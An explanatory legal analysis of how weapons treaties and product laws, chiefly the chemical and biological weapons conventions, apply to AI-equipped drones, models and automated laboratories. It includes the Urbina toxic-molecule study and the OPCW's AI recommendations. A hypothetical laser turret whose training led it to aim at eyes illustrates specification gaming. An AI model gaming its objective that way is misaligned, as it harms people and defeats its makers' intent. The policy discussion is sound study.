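# How existing treaties and product laws apply when AI is added to the things they regulate

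## What the regimes regulate and how to read their definitions

Separate treaties and national laws regulate chemical weapons, landmines, laser weapons, exported goods, medical devices and road vehicles. Most predate the trained software that manufacturers now build into these objects. Whether an old law applies to a new object depends on how the law defines what it regulates, and lawyers have established methods for interpreting such definitions. A *regime* here means a treaty or law together with the bodies that interpret it, inspect for compliance and enforce it. A regime *covers* an object that meets its legal definition, even if nobody can check whether the object meets it and nobody enforces the law.

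The legal category of a product containing AI follows from what the product carries and does, and the AI module could be much the same in every category. For example, a small drone might have a target-recognition module, with a camera and a processor running a neural network trained on labelled pictures to tell people, cars and armoured vehicles apart. If a surveyor uses the drone to count cars, the main legal question is whether the seller needs an export licence. If it carries a canister of nerve agent, the agent is a chemical weapon. If it has a sprayer built to spread anthrax, the ban on biological weapons applies. If it is parked beside a track with an explosive charge that goes off when the network recognises a soldier, it may be an anti-personnel mine. If it has a laser built to burn out retinas, it falls under a protocol on blinding weapons. If it carries a grenade and the network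 picks the target in flight, no weapon-specific treaty in force fits it, though the general law of war still applies. If the network is retrained on chest X-rays and the module is installed in a hospital, it is a medical device.

### The regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and nearly every state belongs to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors and collects declarations. A new member's first declarations are due within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for it, according to *Information About the Convention* from India's national authority (NACWC). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. NTI, an American non-profit that tracks weapons treaties, counts 190 ratifications.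 The members meet every five years to review the treaty and agree on how to interpret it.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans anti-personnel mines. According to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), it had more than 165 member states by 2024, not including China, Russia or the United States. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025. The treaty therefore no longer bars Lithuania from buying a device, even if the device meets the treaty's definition exactly. According to the demining charity MAG, Finland's withdrawal was due to take effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The treaty also has no inspectorate. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a project run by campaigners, serves as what the International Law Commission, the UN's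 body of legal experts, calls a de facto monitoring regime.

A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans blinding lasers. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans bombs and shells that scatter small explosives. Each has a little over 100 members, who interpret it at their own meetings. Where none of these treaties covers a weapon, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions still limits how armies fight. Most states have joined it, but the United States has not. Its Article 36 requires each member to check for itself whether a new weapon would be lawful.

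National authorities run the civilian regimes, some of which are based on international agreements. For export control, groups of states, chiefly the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement, negotiate lists of sensitive goods. Each government writes the lists into its own law, adds to them and decides on licences. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides which medical devices companies may sell. In the European Union, private certification firms called notified bodies assess most of the riskier devices under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI inside these devices, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what both laws mean. Road vehicles are covered by the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Most of Europe and several dozen other states belong to it, and they work on its text in a UN forum in Geneva.

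### Four kinds of definition

Some of these laws use a *purpose test*, which depends on what somebody intends the thing for. The OPCW's published text of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the purpose, so an owner cannot make a warehouse full of nerve agent lawful by calling it research. AI changes little about this kind of definition. The intentions are still people's, and the definition covers toxic chemicals regardless of their origin or method of production, including those proposed by a machine-learning model. AI matters mostly because what somebody asked a model to optimise can be evidence of what they wanted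 the product for.

A *design test* depends on what the maker built the thing to do. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the blinding-laser protocol as covering laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the unaided eye, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The magazine noted that this wording still allowed lasers for use against optical equipment. The protocol can therefore ban one laser and allow another of equal power because their makers built them for different jobs. AI causes more trouble for design tests than for the others, because it is often unclear what the makers of trained software built it to do.

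A *trigger test* classifies a device by what sets it off. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* reprints the treaty definition, under which a mine is anti-personnel if it is designed "to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". AI adds steps between the person and the explosion. A sensor registers something, a network classifies it, and a program compares the result with a threshold. It is then arguable whether the person's presence or the program's output set off the charge. This definition also uses the word "designed", which raises the same difficulties for mines as it does for lasers.

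A *list test* depends on technical parameters in a published list. The Wassenaar entry for drones, numbered 9A012 in European and American law, covers unmanned aircraft designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's sight if, for instance, they can stay up for an hour or more. Adding a recognition module affects the result only if its weight and power draw reduce a drone's flight time from, say, 65 minutes to under an hour, where the entry also requires that the drone can fly in strong gusts. Fixed parameters make lists easy to apply, but a list doesn't cover a new capability until governments add it. Most export laws therefore include a catch-all control, which can require a licence for unlisted goods depending on their end use or end user.

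Many laws combine these tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a purpose test to chemicals and a design test to munitions and the equipment used with them. Its lists, the Schedules, only pick out chemicals for inspection, so an unlisted poison is still a weapon if somebody intends it as one. The *Biological Weapons Convention* (ICRC text) likewise applies a purpose test to germs and toxins and a design test to "weapons, equipment or means of delivery". Medical device law in the United States and Europe starts from intended use, so a company's labels and advertising can decide whether its software is a device. In the example of the drone carrying a nerve agent, the agent and the aircraft fall under different tests in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Adding AI to the aircraft doesn't change the answer for the agent but may change it for the aircraft.

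### The rules for reading a treaty

Two articles in the "Interpretation of Treaties" section of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set out how to interpret a treaty. They also reflect customary law, which binds even states that are not parties to the convention. In 2009, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied them to an 1858 treaty in a case against Nicaragua, which was not a party. This matters for weapons law because the United States has not ratified the convention either.

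Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the interpreter reads a treaty's words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. These elements have no order of rank, and the International Law Commission describes their application as a single combined operation. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the drafting history only to confirm a meaning already reached, or to settle the meaning when Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure or leads to an absurd result.

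In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice had to interpret a treaty that gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate a Nicaraguan river "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", so that only boats carrying goods had the right. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce" and wanted the right to cover tourist and official boats too. The Court accepted Costa Rica's translation, chiefly because Nicaragua's made the rest of the sentence meaningless. It found support in another article of the treaty, where "objetos" could only mean purposes, and in an unratified treaty of the previous year, where the same two states had used "artículos de comercio" to refer to goods. It also relied on the English translations that both governments had supplied in 1887. But the Court rejected Costa Rica's widest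 reading, under which commerce included every kind of contact between people, because nearly all navigation would then qualify and the limit to commerce would have virtually no effect.

Nicaragua had also argued that the Court should read the right narrowly because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. A government that wants its new weapon outside a ban can make the same argument, since every ban limits what a state may do. The Court rejected Nicaragua's argument, holding that a clause limiting a state's powers should be read like any other, without favouring a narrow or a wide result.

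When a treaty is applied to something its drafters never saw, a later agreement between the parties is often the most useful guide to its meaning. In 1991, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention specified at their review conference that the treaty covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans, which Article I does not spell out. In 2006, the Sixth Review Conference declared that it covers all agents and toxins, "naturally or artificially created or altered", however they were made. Neither statement needed ratification. *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (UN General Assembly, 2019) contains the International Law Commission's conclusions on when such agreements count. An agreement on interpretation need not be legally binding, but it must express a common understanding that the parties know of and accept.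 It carries more weight the clearer and more specific it is. Adoption by consensus is not enough if the parties did not agree in substance.

Practice is harder to use because it must show the agreement of the parties as a whole, which one state's conduct cannot do alone. Silence can count as acceptance, but only where the circumstances called for a reaction, and the Commission found in its survey of the case law that courts do not infer acceptance easily. If one government announced that its AI-equipped weapon fell outside a ban and the others said nothing, their silence would be weak evidence of acceptance without proof that they had reason to respond. Reports by campaigners or by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) are not themselves practice. They can help an interpreter find out what states have done, but the Commission advises reading them critically because these organizations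 may have their own aims.

The parties' power to reinterpret a treaty also has limits. A draft article of the Vienna Convention would have let parties modify a treaty through their practice alone, but the negotiating states rejected it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Since then, international courts have mostly avoided saying that practice has modified a treaty, preferring to accept broad interpretations, some of them hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the text. The Commission concedes that the line between interpreting and amending can be difficult or impossible to draw in practice. An agreed reading can therefore stretch a definition a long way, but the text counts for much more when the parties have not agreed on one.

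Under Article 32, drafting history plays a smaller part in interpretation than the treaty's text. The ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* is useful to an interpreter because it goes through the discussions behind each article of the laser protocol. The position of the American delegate Michael Matheson is also useful. In January 1995 he opposed any such protocol because it would create difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers. His position helps explain why the text adopted nine months later covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, but it could not override that text if the text were clear.

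### When an old word takes a new meaning

Nicaragua also argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858, and that a treaty should keep its original meaning. The Court agreed that the parties' intention at the time is what counts, but held that parties sometimes intend a word's meaning to evolve. As a general rule, it will presume this when they chose a generic term whose meaning they must have known was likely to change, and when the treaty is to last for a very long time. "Commerce" was generic and the right was perpetual, so the present meaning governed and boats carrying paying tourists had the right to sail, though police boats did not. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) quotes a post by Marko Milanovic, who criticized the reasoning and summed it up as requiring the word to be updated every time anyone applies the treaty. Judge Skotnikov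 reached the same result more cautiously. Tourist boats had used the river for at least a decade without protest from Nicaragua, which he thought suggested an agreement on the point.

In other cases, the Court kept a term's original meaning, as with "dispute" in an 1836 treaty and "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 treaty. According to the Commission, rulings that keep the meaning fixed mostly concern specific terms, such as a watershed or the mouth of a river, while rulings that let it evolve concern general ones, such as "natural resources" in world trade law. The Commission declined to endorse either approach as the normal one and advised caution in each case.

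The Iron Rhine arbitration comes closer to the problem of AI. It concerned a railway across the Netherlands that Belgium wanted to reopen under old treaties between the two countries. The tribunal observed that the case involved changes in railway technology, not the interpretation of a generic term. It allowed an evolving interpretation even of rather technical rules, largely because the arrangement would otherwise have stopped working. Someone who wants to keep a weapons ban effective can cite this. Opponents can answer that two neighbours keeping a railway usable have little in common with a hundred governments that each accepted a ban on agreed terms, and that the ICJ's evolving readings have so far stayed within the possible meaning of the text.

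Treaties can cover most AI-equipped objects without any change in the meaning of their words. A drone with a neural network, for example, is a "device" and "equipment" in the sense those words had in 1993. The doctrine matters when a word depends on an assumption that no longer holds once AI is added. The clearest example is "driver" in the road traffic convention, where the members chose to amend the text.

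### What "designed" means for trained software

In its ordinary sense, "designed" implies that a maker decided what a thing should do and built it to do that. An inspector can often tell what the maker of an older weapon decided by examining the weapon. For example, whether a mine's pressure plate triggers under a footstep or only under the weight of a truck shows whether the mine is meant for people or vehicles.

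The developers of a neural network do not decide its behaviour in this way. They choose examples, labels and a score to maximise, and the training process adjusts the network's parameters until the score is high. Suppose engineers train a laser turret in simulation to stop enemy vehicles by dazzling their cameras, and score it on how fast each vehicle stops. In trials, they find that it has learned to aim at the drivers' eyes, which works faster. Is the turret a weapon "specifically designed" to blind?

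On one reading, the turret is not designed to blind. The engineers meant it to target cameras, the blinding is a fault, and ordinary weapons have faults too. On the other reading, design includes choosing which trained version to release, so engineers who saw the trial results and shipped the turret anyway chose what it does. The readings differ on whether a maker must want an effect or only know about it, and the treaty texts do not settle this. The second reading seems better suited to trained software, because a person chooses the software's behaviour only when deciding to release a tested version. But under that reading, every error in a test report could count as a design feature, so there must be a threshold for how frequent or how useful the effect has to be, and no treaty supplies one.

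Software often has more than one use. The laser protocol allows for this, since one blinding function among several is enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no similar wording for munitions and equipment, so a crop-spraying drone whose network can follow a crowd as well as a row of vines is hard to call "specifically designed" for poisoning people. The treaty's wording on production facilities supports this reading. The drafters wrote "designed, constructed or used" for facilities but only "specifically designed" for munitions. In the river case, the judges took a change of wording between two successive treaties as a sign that the parties meant something different, and that inference is at least as strong within a single treaty. So flying a farm drone in a gas attack does not by itself make the drone a chemical weapon, although the gas it carries is one.

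A manufacturer can change what a weapon responds to years after selling it by sending it an update. The Mine Ban Treaty's definition uses only the word "designed", so an interpreter must either treat the update as a new act of design or hold that the design was complete when the mine left the factory. Two national laws avoid this difficulty. The Government of Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to go off at a person, and the Australian Government (1998) used the same three verbs in another order. An update that makes a vehicle mine respond to people is an alteration under either law. Legislation counts as practice under a treaty, but the laws of two states do not establish what all the parties agree on, so they are only supplementary material under Article 32. They are also ambiguous, because the two governments may have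 thought that the treaty already covered altered mines, or they may have thought it did not and filled the gap with domestic law.

Whichever reading prevails, most of the evidence of design is outside the object, in the training data, the labels, the scoring rule, the test reports and the record of which version was running on a given day. An inspector who takes a weapon apart sees none of that. Medical regulators have gone furthest in asking for it. In the United States, the regulator can authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which lists later software changes that need no new application.

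### The questions and the possible answers

For any AI-equipped object and any regime, five questions need an answer:

1. Does the regime cover the object? This means finding the definition, seeing which tests it uses, and applying them to each part separately, since a payload and its carrier may fall under different ones.
2. Does the AI make a difference? An object may enter a definition because of its software, leave it because of its software, or stay where it was.
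3. Do the duties change? A device may remain in the same legal category and still need new tests, a new licence or a new application after an update.
4. Can an inspector see the software? Some regimes have no inspectors, and others have inspectors whose powers date from a time when the hardware was all there was to inspect.
5. Has anyone had to answer for a breach? A definition that no authority has ever applied to an AI-equipped object is a weaker guide than one with decided cases behind it.

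The first two questions lead to one of four results. An object may be *covered as it stands*, like a toxic chemical that a model designed and somebody means to use as a weapon. It may be *covered by an agreed reading*, like artificially created germs under the 2006 declaration, where the text might have been enough but the parties removed the doubt. It may be *covered only after amendment*, when the text can't be read broadly enough to include it or the members prefer not to read it that way, as with the road traffic convention's requirement for a driver. Or it may be *not covered*, like the drone that chooses where to drop its grenade, which falls outside the weapon-specific treaties. That last result applies to one regime at a time. The grenade drone is still subject to the law of war when an army uses it, to Article 36 before a member of Additional Protocol I brings it into service, and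 to export control when someone ships it abroad.

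## Deciding whether an AI-equipped chemical device is a chemical weapon

Suppose an army owns a drone with a tank of poisonous liquid and a nozzle. With no operator involved, a neural network on board finds people on the ground, steers the drone above them and opens the nozzle. An automated laboratory made the liquid from a recipe that another model proposed. The liquid, the drone, the software and the laboratory each raise a separate legal question.

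The definition of chemical weapons in Article II(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers (a) toxic chemicals, (b) munitions and devices, and (c) certain equipment. These count "together or separately", so a drone built specifically to spread toxic chemicals can be a chemical weapon even with its tank empty. The classification matters because a member state must declare and destroy every chemical weapon it owns.

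### The liquid in the tank

The treaty defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them through its chemical action on their bodies. A herbicide that harms only plants does not meet this definition, even if an army sprays it from a drone. The treaty also covers precursors, the reactants used to make toxic chemicals. If the drone carried two milder liquids that formed a poison when mixed, both would count as precursors.

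Under limb (a), whether a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon depends on its intended purpose. Somebody filled the tank to poison soldiers, so the liquid was a chemical weapon before the drone took off, and it would have been one even if it had stayed in storage. The treaty lets armies hold toxic chemicals for military purposes that do not depend on using their toxicity as a method of warfare, which is why toxic rocket fuel is lawful.

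Tear gas is a harder case because its legality depends on how it is used. The treaty classes it as a riot control agent, meaning a chemical not listed in the schedules that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects soon wear off. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, so a police force may own a drone that releases tear gas over a riot, and the definition doesn't require a human to trigger the release. Using the same drone on a battlefield breaks Article I(5), in which each member "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare" (treaty text from the Alva Myrdal Centre).

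Under the text of limb (a), tear gas used in warfare also seems to be a chemical weapon, since warfare is not a permitted purpose. Governments do not always describe it that way. When the United States sanctioned Russia in May 2024, it found that Russia had used "a chemical weapon called chloropicrin" as well as riot control agents, according to a summary by FDD (2024), an American think tank. Chloropicrin is on one of the treaty's schedules, so it cannot be a riot control agent. The label matters little when deciding whether a use is lawful, because the treaty bans using either in warfare. It matters more for stocks, since a member has to destroy chemical weapons but may keep tear gas for its police.

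### Molecules that no chemist has made

The schedules only identify chemicals for inspection, so the treaty prohibits using a new poison invented by an AI model as a weapon, just as it prohibits using mustard gas. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was not on any schedule at the time, but its use still breached the treaty.

In the best-known AI case, published in 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues used a commercial drug-discovery model to show that misuse was possible. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known chemical warfare agents, according to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The models available now are far stronger than the one they used.

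A structure stored on a disk is not a chemical, so limb (a) does not yet apply. But Article I forbids members to *develop* chemical weapons. A state laboratory that ran the same search to choose a new agent would arguably have started developing one, even though a chemist would still have to make and test the candidates. The treaty does not define when development begins. The 2022 team's work is much easier to classify, since research and protection against chemical weapons are both permitted purposes.

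The schedules matter for detection. Members declare the plants that make scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit them. Plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals must be declared only if they produce tens or hundreds of tonnes. A small batch of a new poison can therefore go undeclared and be missed by routine inspections, even though any amount is illegal if someone intends it as a weapon. The OPCW report estimates that thousands of potential relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and lie outside current controls. It recommends that the OPCW use AI to map them and to look for gaps that unscheduled precursors leave in verification.

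The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which any member may demand at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years.

### The drone

Limb (b) covers only munitions and devices "specifically designed" to kill or injure by releasing a chemical that falls under limb (a). A drone that a factory built around a tank and nozzle in order to poison troops is a chemical weapon. If the army instead bought a camera drone with a hook that can drop any load, the drone isn't a chemical weapon, though a gas grenade on the hook may be.

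Suppose someone installs software trained only to find and spray people on an ordinary crop-spraying drone, without changing the hardware. If "device" means only the hardware, the drone stays outside limb (b). If it means the working machine, including its software, then whoever trained and installed the software has specifically designed a device for poisoning people. The second reading seems better, because a drone cannot operate without software, and nobody would classify a guided missile without considering its guidance system. A farm drone whose software can follow either a crowd or a row of vines is different, because that software has an ordinary use.

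Under the second reading, though, wiping the drone's memory would take the drone out of the definition in seconds, and reinstalling the file would bring it back. That fits poorly with the treaty's rules on destruction, which are based on members disabling their weapons for good.

Limb (b) also depends on the purpose test in limb (a), since the harm must come from a chemical that limb (a) covers. A tear-gas drone that a company builds for police forces falls outside limb (b) because it releases a chemical with a permitted purpose. A nearly identical drone built for clearing trenches would fall within limb (b) if limb (a) covers tear gas used in war. Autonomy does not affect any of this, because the text refers to the "employment" of the device, and an army employs an autonomous drone when it launches it.

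### Whether software is "equipment"

Limb (c) covers "any equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of limb (b) weapons. No published OPCW decision settles whether targeting software sold by itself, as a file, can count as equipment.

The argument against counting software as equipment starts from ordinary usage, in which equipment is physical. Elsewhere, Article II refers to buildings "housing such equipment" and to materials flowing through it, which only makes sense for hardware. The destruction rules support the same reading, because inspectors can verify that a member has crushed a shell but not that it has deleted every copy of a file.

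The argument that "equipment" in the Chemical Weapons Convention can include software relies on the ICJ's reasoning about "commerce" in the Costa Rican river case. "Equipment" is a generic word and the Convention has unlimited duration, so the drafters can be presumed to have expected the word's meaning to change. The preamble also states the aim of completely excluding the possibility of chemical weapons being used. Fire-control computers already depended on their programs to work in 1993, when the Convention opened for signature.

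Both readings can cover software inside a control unit that a company built for a chemical munition, because the unit is hardware and the program specialises it for that use. They differ on a software file on its own. The narrow reading looks stronger in that case, mainly because a member state could never prove that it had met its duty to destroy the file.

General-purpose software for recognising people falls outside limb (c) whether or not software counts as equipment, because nobody designed it specifically for chemical munitions. A model that designs molecules also falls outside it, because limb (c) concerns the *employment* of munitions, and inventing a poison comes long before that. So the Urbina model would not be a chemical weapon even if all software were equipment.

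Article I of the treaty also applies to such models, because it forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty bans. "In any way" is broad enough to include providing a file, an account on a design platform or technical advice. A government that gave a molecule-design model to another state's chemical weapons programme would be in breach, whether or not the model itself counted as a chemical weapon. It is much less clear that a government assists anyone when a company in its territory publishes a general chemistry model and a stranger misuses it, because the text does not specify what the helper has to know.

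Article VI adds a duty better suited to this situation, requiring members to adopt "the necessary measures" to ensure that people develop, produce and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. In a note to its Executive Council, the OPCW (2026) interprets this duty as covering the management of a chemical's whole life cycle, including regulation and national risk assessment. A government that wants to license synthesis-planning services or remote laboratories can cite Article VI as a treaty basis.

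Private people are subject to national criminal law, which Article VII requires members to enact. According to the same OPCW note, 131 of the 193 members have laws covering all the basic measures it checks for, 36 report covering only some, and 26 have reported no law or sent no information. A person who sells software to a weapons programme may therefore be prosecuted in one country but not in another. National laws that copy the treaty also leave the software question open. India's implementing Act, as published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, repeats the three limbs almost word for word, so an Indian court would have to decide for itself what "equipment" means. Where national law makes it a crime to help develop a weapon, a prosecutor would probably find it easier to bring that charge than to prove that a file is a weapon.

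### Automated laboratories

An OPCW working group's 2026 report on AI distinguishes two kinds of automated laboratory. In a *cloud laboratory*, customers send instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry them out. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. The report cites a paper in which the research organisation RAND identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories.

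Neither kind of laboratory is a chemical weapon, because a laboratory is not a munition and has no direct connection with the use of one. A chemical it makes falls under limb (a) if the customer wants it as a weapon.

The treaty also has a separate category, the chemical weapons production facility, which members must declare and eventually destroy. It covers equipment designed, built or *used* since 1946 for the last stage of making any chemical on Schedule 1, the strictest list, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Because use is enough, a single order for such a chemical could in principle bring an ordinary laboratory into this category. However, the definition excludes facilities with the capacity to synthesise less than one tonne of these chemicals a year, and a robot that works in grams is far below that limit.

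The production capacity of a self-driving laboratory could be hard to calculate, because the treaty bases capacity on the process in use or planned, and such a laboratory may change its process with every run. For now this hardly matters because the quantities are so small, but it would matter if someone built automated plants that could switch products at industrial scale.

So the laboratory itself is usually not covered, but the people who order and run the work are. The ban on producing chemical weapons applies to any quantity. Enforcement is difficult because the customer, the robots and the software company may be in three different countries, each with its own criminal law on chemical weapons or none. The OPCW group points out that detection is also harder, because authorities have traditionally watched who buys chemicals and apparatus. A cloud laboratory's customer buys neither, and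 the provider buys them for hundreds of legitimate users at once. However, a cloud laboratory can keep a digital record of every instruction, which a chemist working alone would be unlikely to do.

### What the OPCW's working group recommended

The OPCW's Director-General announced the working group in July 2024, and its mandate covered 2025. It had 15 members from 14 member states. Three came from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and 12 from outside, including people from Google DeepMind, the Austrian army and a Canadian company that sells AI for chemistry. They were to report on the state of the technology in six areas, from synthesis planning to inspector training, and its implications for the treaty. Their report came out in March 2026.

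The group's report makes 16 recommendations: two on monitoring the technology, four on outreach, three on verification, five on the OPCW's own staff and tools, and two on helping member states. Many concern how the OPCW might use AI itself, for example to spot inconsistencies in members' declarations, with a person checking the output. The group recommends that the OPCW formally monitor automated laboratories, talk regularly to leading developers and run exercises on real uses. It does not propose that members declare such laboratories or open them to inspection.

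The group also wants a list of signs of AI misuse that national authorities could look out for. It offers four candidates:

- somebody acquires or makes scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate context;
- a synthesis platform receives unusual patterns of queries;
- a user sends sensitive queries through an anonymised connection;
- somebody rapidly prototypes new precursors or intermediates.

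The last of these also describes ordinary work at a drug company, so the list's usefulness will depend on how well someone can judge context. Platform operators are best placed to do that because they see the queries. The OPCW report acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the group relies on persuasion. It suggests that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, paying special attention to those that give the public access without checking identity, and make the companies aware of the risks. It also discusses safeguards that companies could adopt, such as screening requests and testing models before release. Some of these safeguards come from work on biological design tools.

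The 16 recommendations include no change to the treaty's text, but they are not a legal opinion that the text is adequate. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, describes the analysis as purely scientific and technical and leaves political questions to the Director-General and the member states. The group's six areas did not include delivery systems, so it never examined a drone that aims and releases by itself. An earlier OPCW meeting in Shanghai came a little closer to this subject. The OPCW's note on it, *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), lists the malicious use of automated weapon systems among the new risks. Participants also stressed the importance of AI guidelines in line with the treaty, though guidelines would not settle whether a file counts as equipment.

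### How members have settled earlier doubts

The members have removed doubts about the treaty's reach before, in two ways. In November 2019 they agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, covering nerve agents of the family used in Salisbury and some related compounds. The additions took effect in June 2020 and were the first the members had ever made to the schedules. The agents were already illegal under limb (a), but the additions made them subject to declarations and inspections. The additions also exposed how little public information exists on these substances, which makes it harder to choose protective and detection equipment, according to the OPCW report. The group thinks AI could help predict the substances' properties and identify other chemicals that members may want to consider adding.

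The second case concerned law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by pumping in an aerosolised anaesthetic, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Whether police could lawfully use such chemicals remained in dispute for years. In December 2021 the members decided that law enforcement, as a permitted purpose, does not include the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. On that understanding, a sedative that a police drone carries for spraying is a chemical weapon.

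The 2021 decision is the closer model for the software question, since the schedules list only chemicals. The members could declare, without any amendment, that "equipment" includes software made specifically to direct chemical munitions. A consensus decision would bind interpreters much more firmly than a majority one. The 2021 decision passed by majority over Russia's opposition, and in a 2014 whaling case the ICJ declined to treat resolutions that some parties, including Japan, had not supported as an agreement on a treaty's meaning. Consensus on software looks unlikely while Russia and its critics accuse each other of chemical attacks.

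### Findings, attribution and consequences

In Syria the OPCW can name the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Its investigators have published one report attributing an attack to Islamic State and four attributing attacks to the armed forces of the former government, the latest in January 2026. The new authorities have accepted the investigators' mandate, but physical evidence can still disappear before inspectors reach it. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. According to an OPCW note, Syrian officials reported that the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors looking for a deleted file would have even less evidence to work with.

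Ukraine offers the closest parallel to the imagined drone, although pilots there flew the drones by camera and the findings do not mention AI. The OPCW has provided technical assistance in Ukraine at the government's request. Its first report (OPCW, 2024) concerns an incident at a border-guard position near Illinka on 20 September 2024. Soldiers heard a drone and then something falling into their trench. The man who went to look found a grenade, smelled something pungent and had streaming eyes for about five minutes. Two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. The report does not identify a perpetrator. A second report (OPCW, 2025) covers three incidents in October 2024.

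The third report comes closest to linking the gas to an aircraft. According to OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), a guard near Mariivka intercepted the video from an approaching drone on 28 February 2025 and recognised power lines close to his dugout. His commander decided to shoot at it when it was about 30 metres away, and it crashed and burned. Investigators recovered two grenades containing CS and found very low levels of CS on the drone's frame. An autonomous drone might transmit no video, and investigators would then need its memory, which a fire like this one could destroy.

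In November 2026, a 79-page Ukrainian investigation concluded that Russian forces had used a Mavic 3, a commercial camera drone, to drop the Illinka grenade. The OPCW found that Ukraine had collected and handled the evidence in line with OPCW standards, but it did not itself say who was responsible (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026). Russia denies using banned munitions. Its envoy claimed that the investigation rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). In 2025, Russia had already objected, in comments to the state news agency TASS, that technical assistance under the treaty does not include interviewing witnesses or investigating. That objection is weaker against the 2026 findings, because Ukraine conducted the investigation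 itself.

The consequences so far are sanctions, statements and one named suspect. On 19 November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors notified a Russian colonel, the commander of an air assault regiment, that they suspected him of ordering at least seven grenade drops between September 2024 and January 2025. They would need him in custody to try him in person. On 25 November more than 30 countries and the EU called for an immediate end to the use of toxic chemicals and riot control agents as a method of warfare (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). By its own count, Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 such cases (UNN, *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов*). The three OPCW reports examine five incidents in total.

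## Deciding whether AI tools and equipment fall under the biological weapons ban

When Ukraine reported tear gas in its trenches, the OPCW could send experts and have laboratories test a grenade. No such body exists for biological weapons, although the ban on them is at least as wide. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring or keeping two groups of things. Paragraph 1 covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that are not justified by a peaceful purpose, such as medicine or protection against disease. Paragraph 2 covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use these agents or toxins "for hostile purposes" or in war.

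The item in question could be a virus that an AI model proposed, a sprayer that a neural network steers, or the model itself, which is only a file. Researchers call a model that proposes viruses a biological design tool. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes these tools from large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, whose main risk is giving information to would-be attackers.

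### An agent that a model designed

Paragraph 1 applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies equally to one designed by an AI model. Whether someone may have it depends on their reason for having it and on whether the type and amount fit that reason. A vaccine company may keep a small stock of a designed virus for its tests, but a state that keeps the same virus for an attack is in breach.

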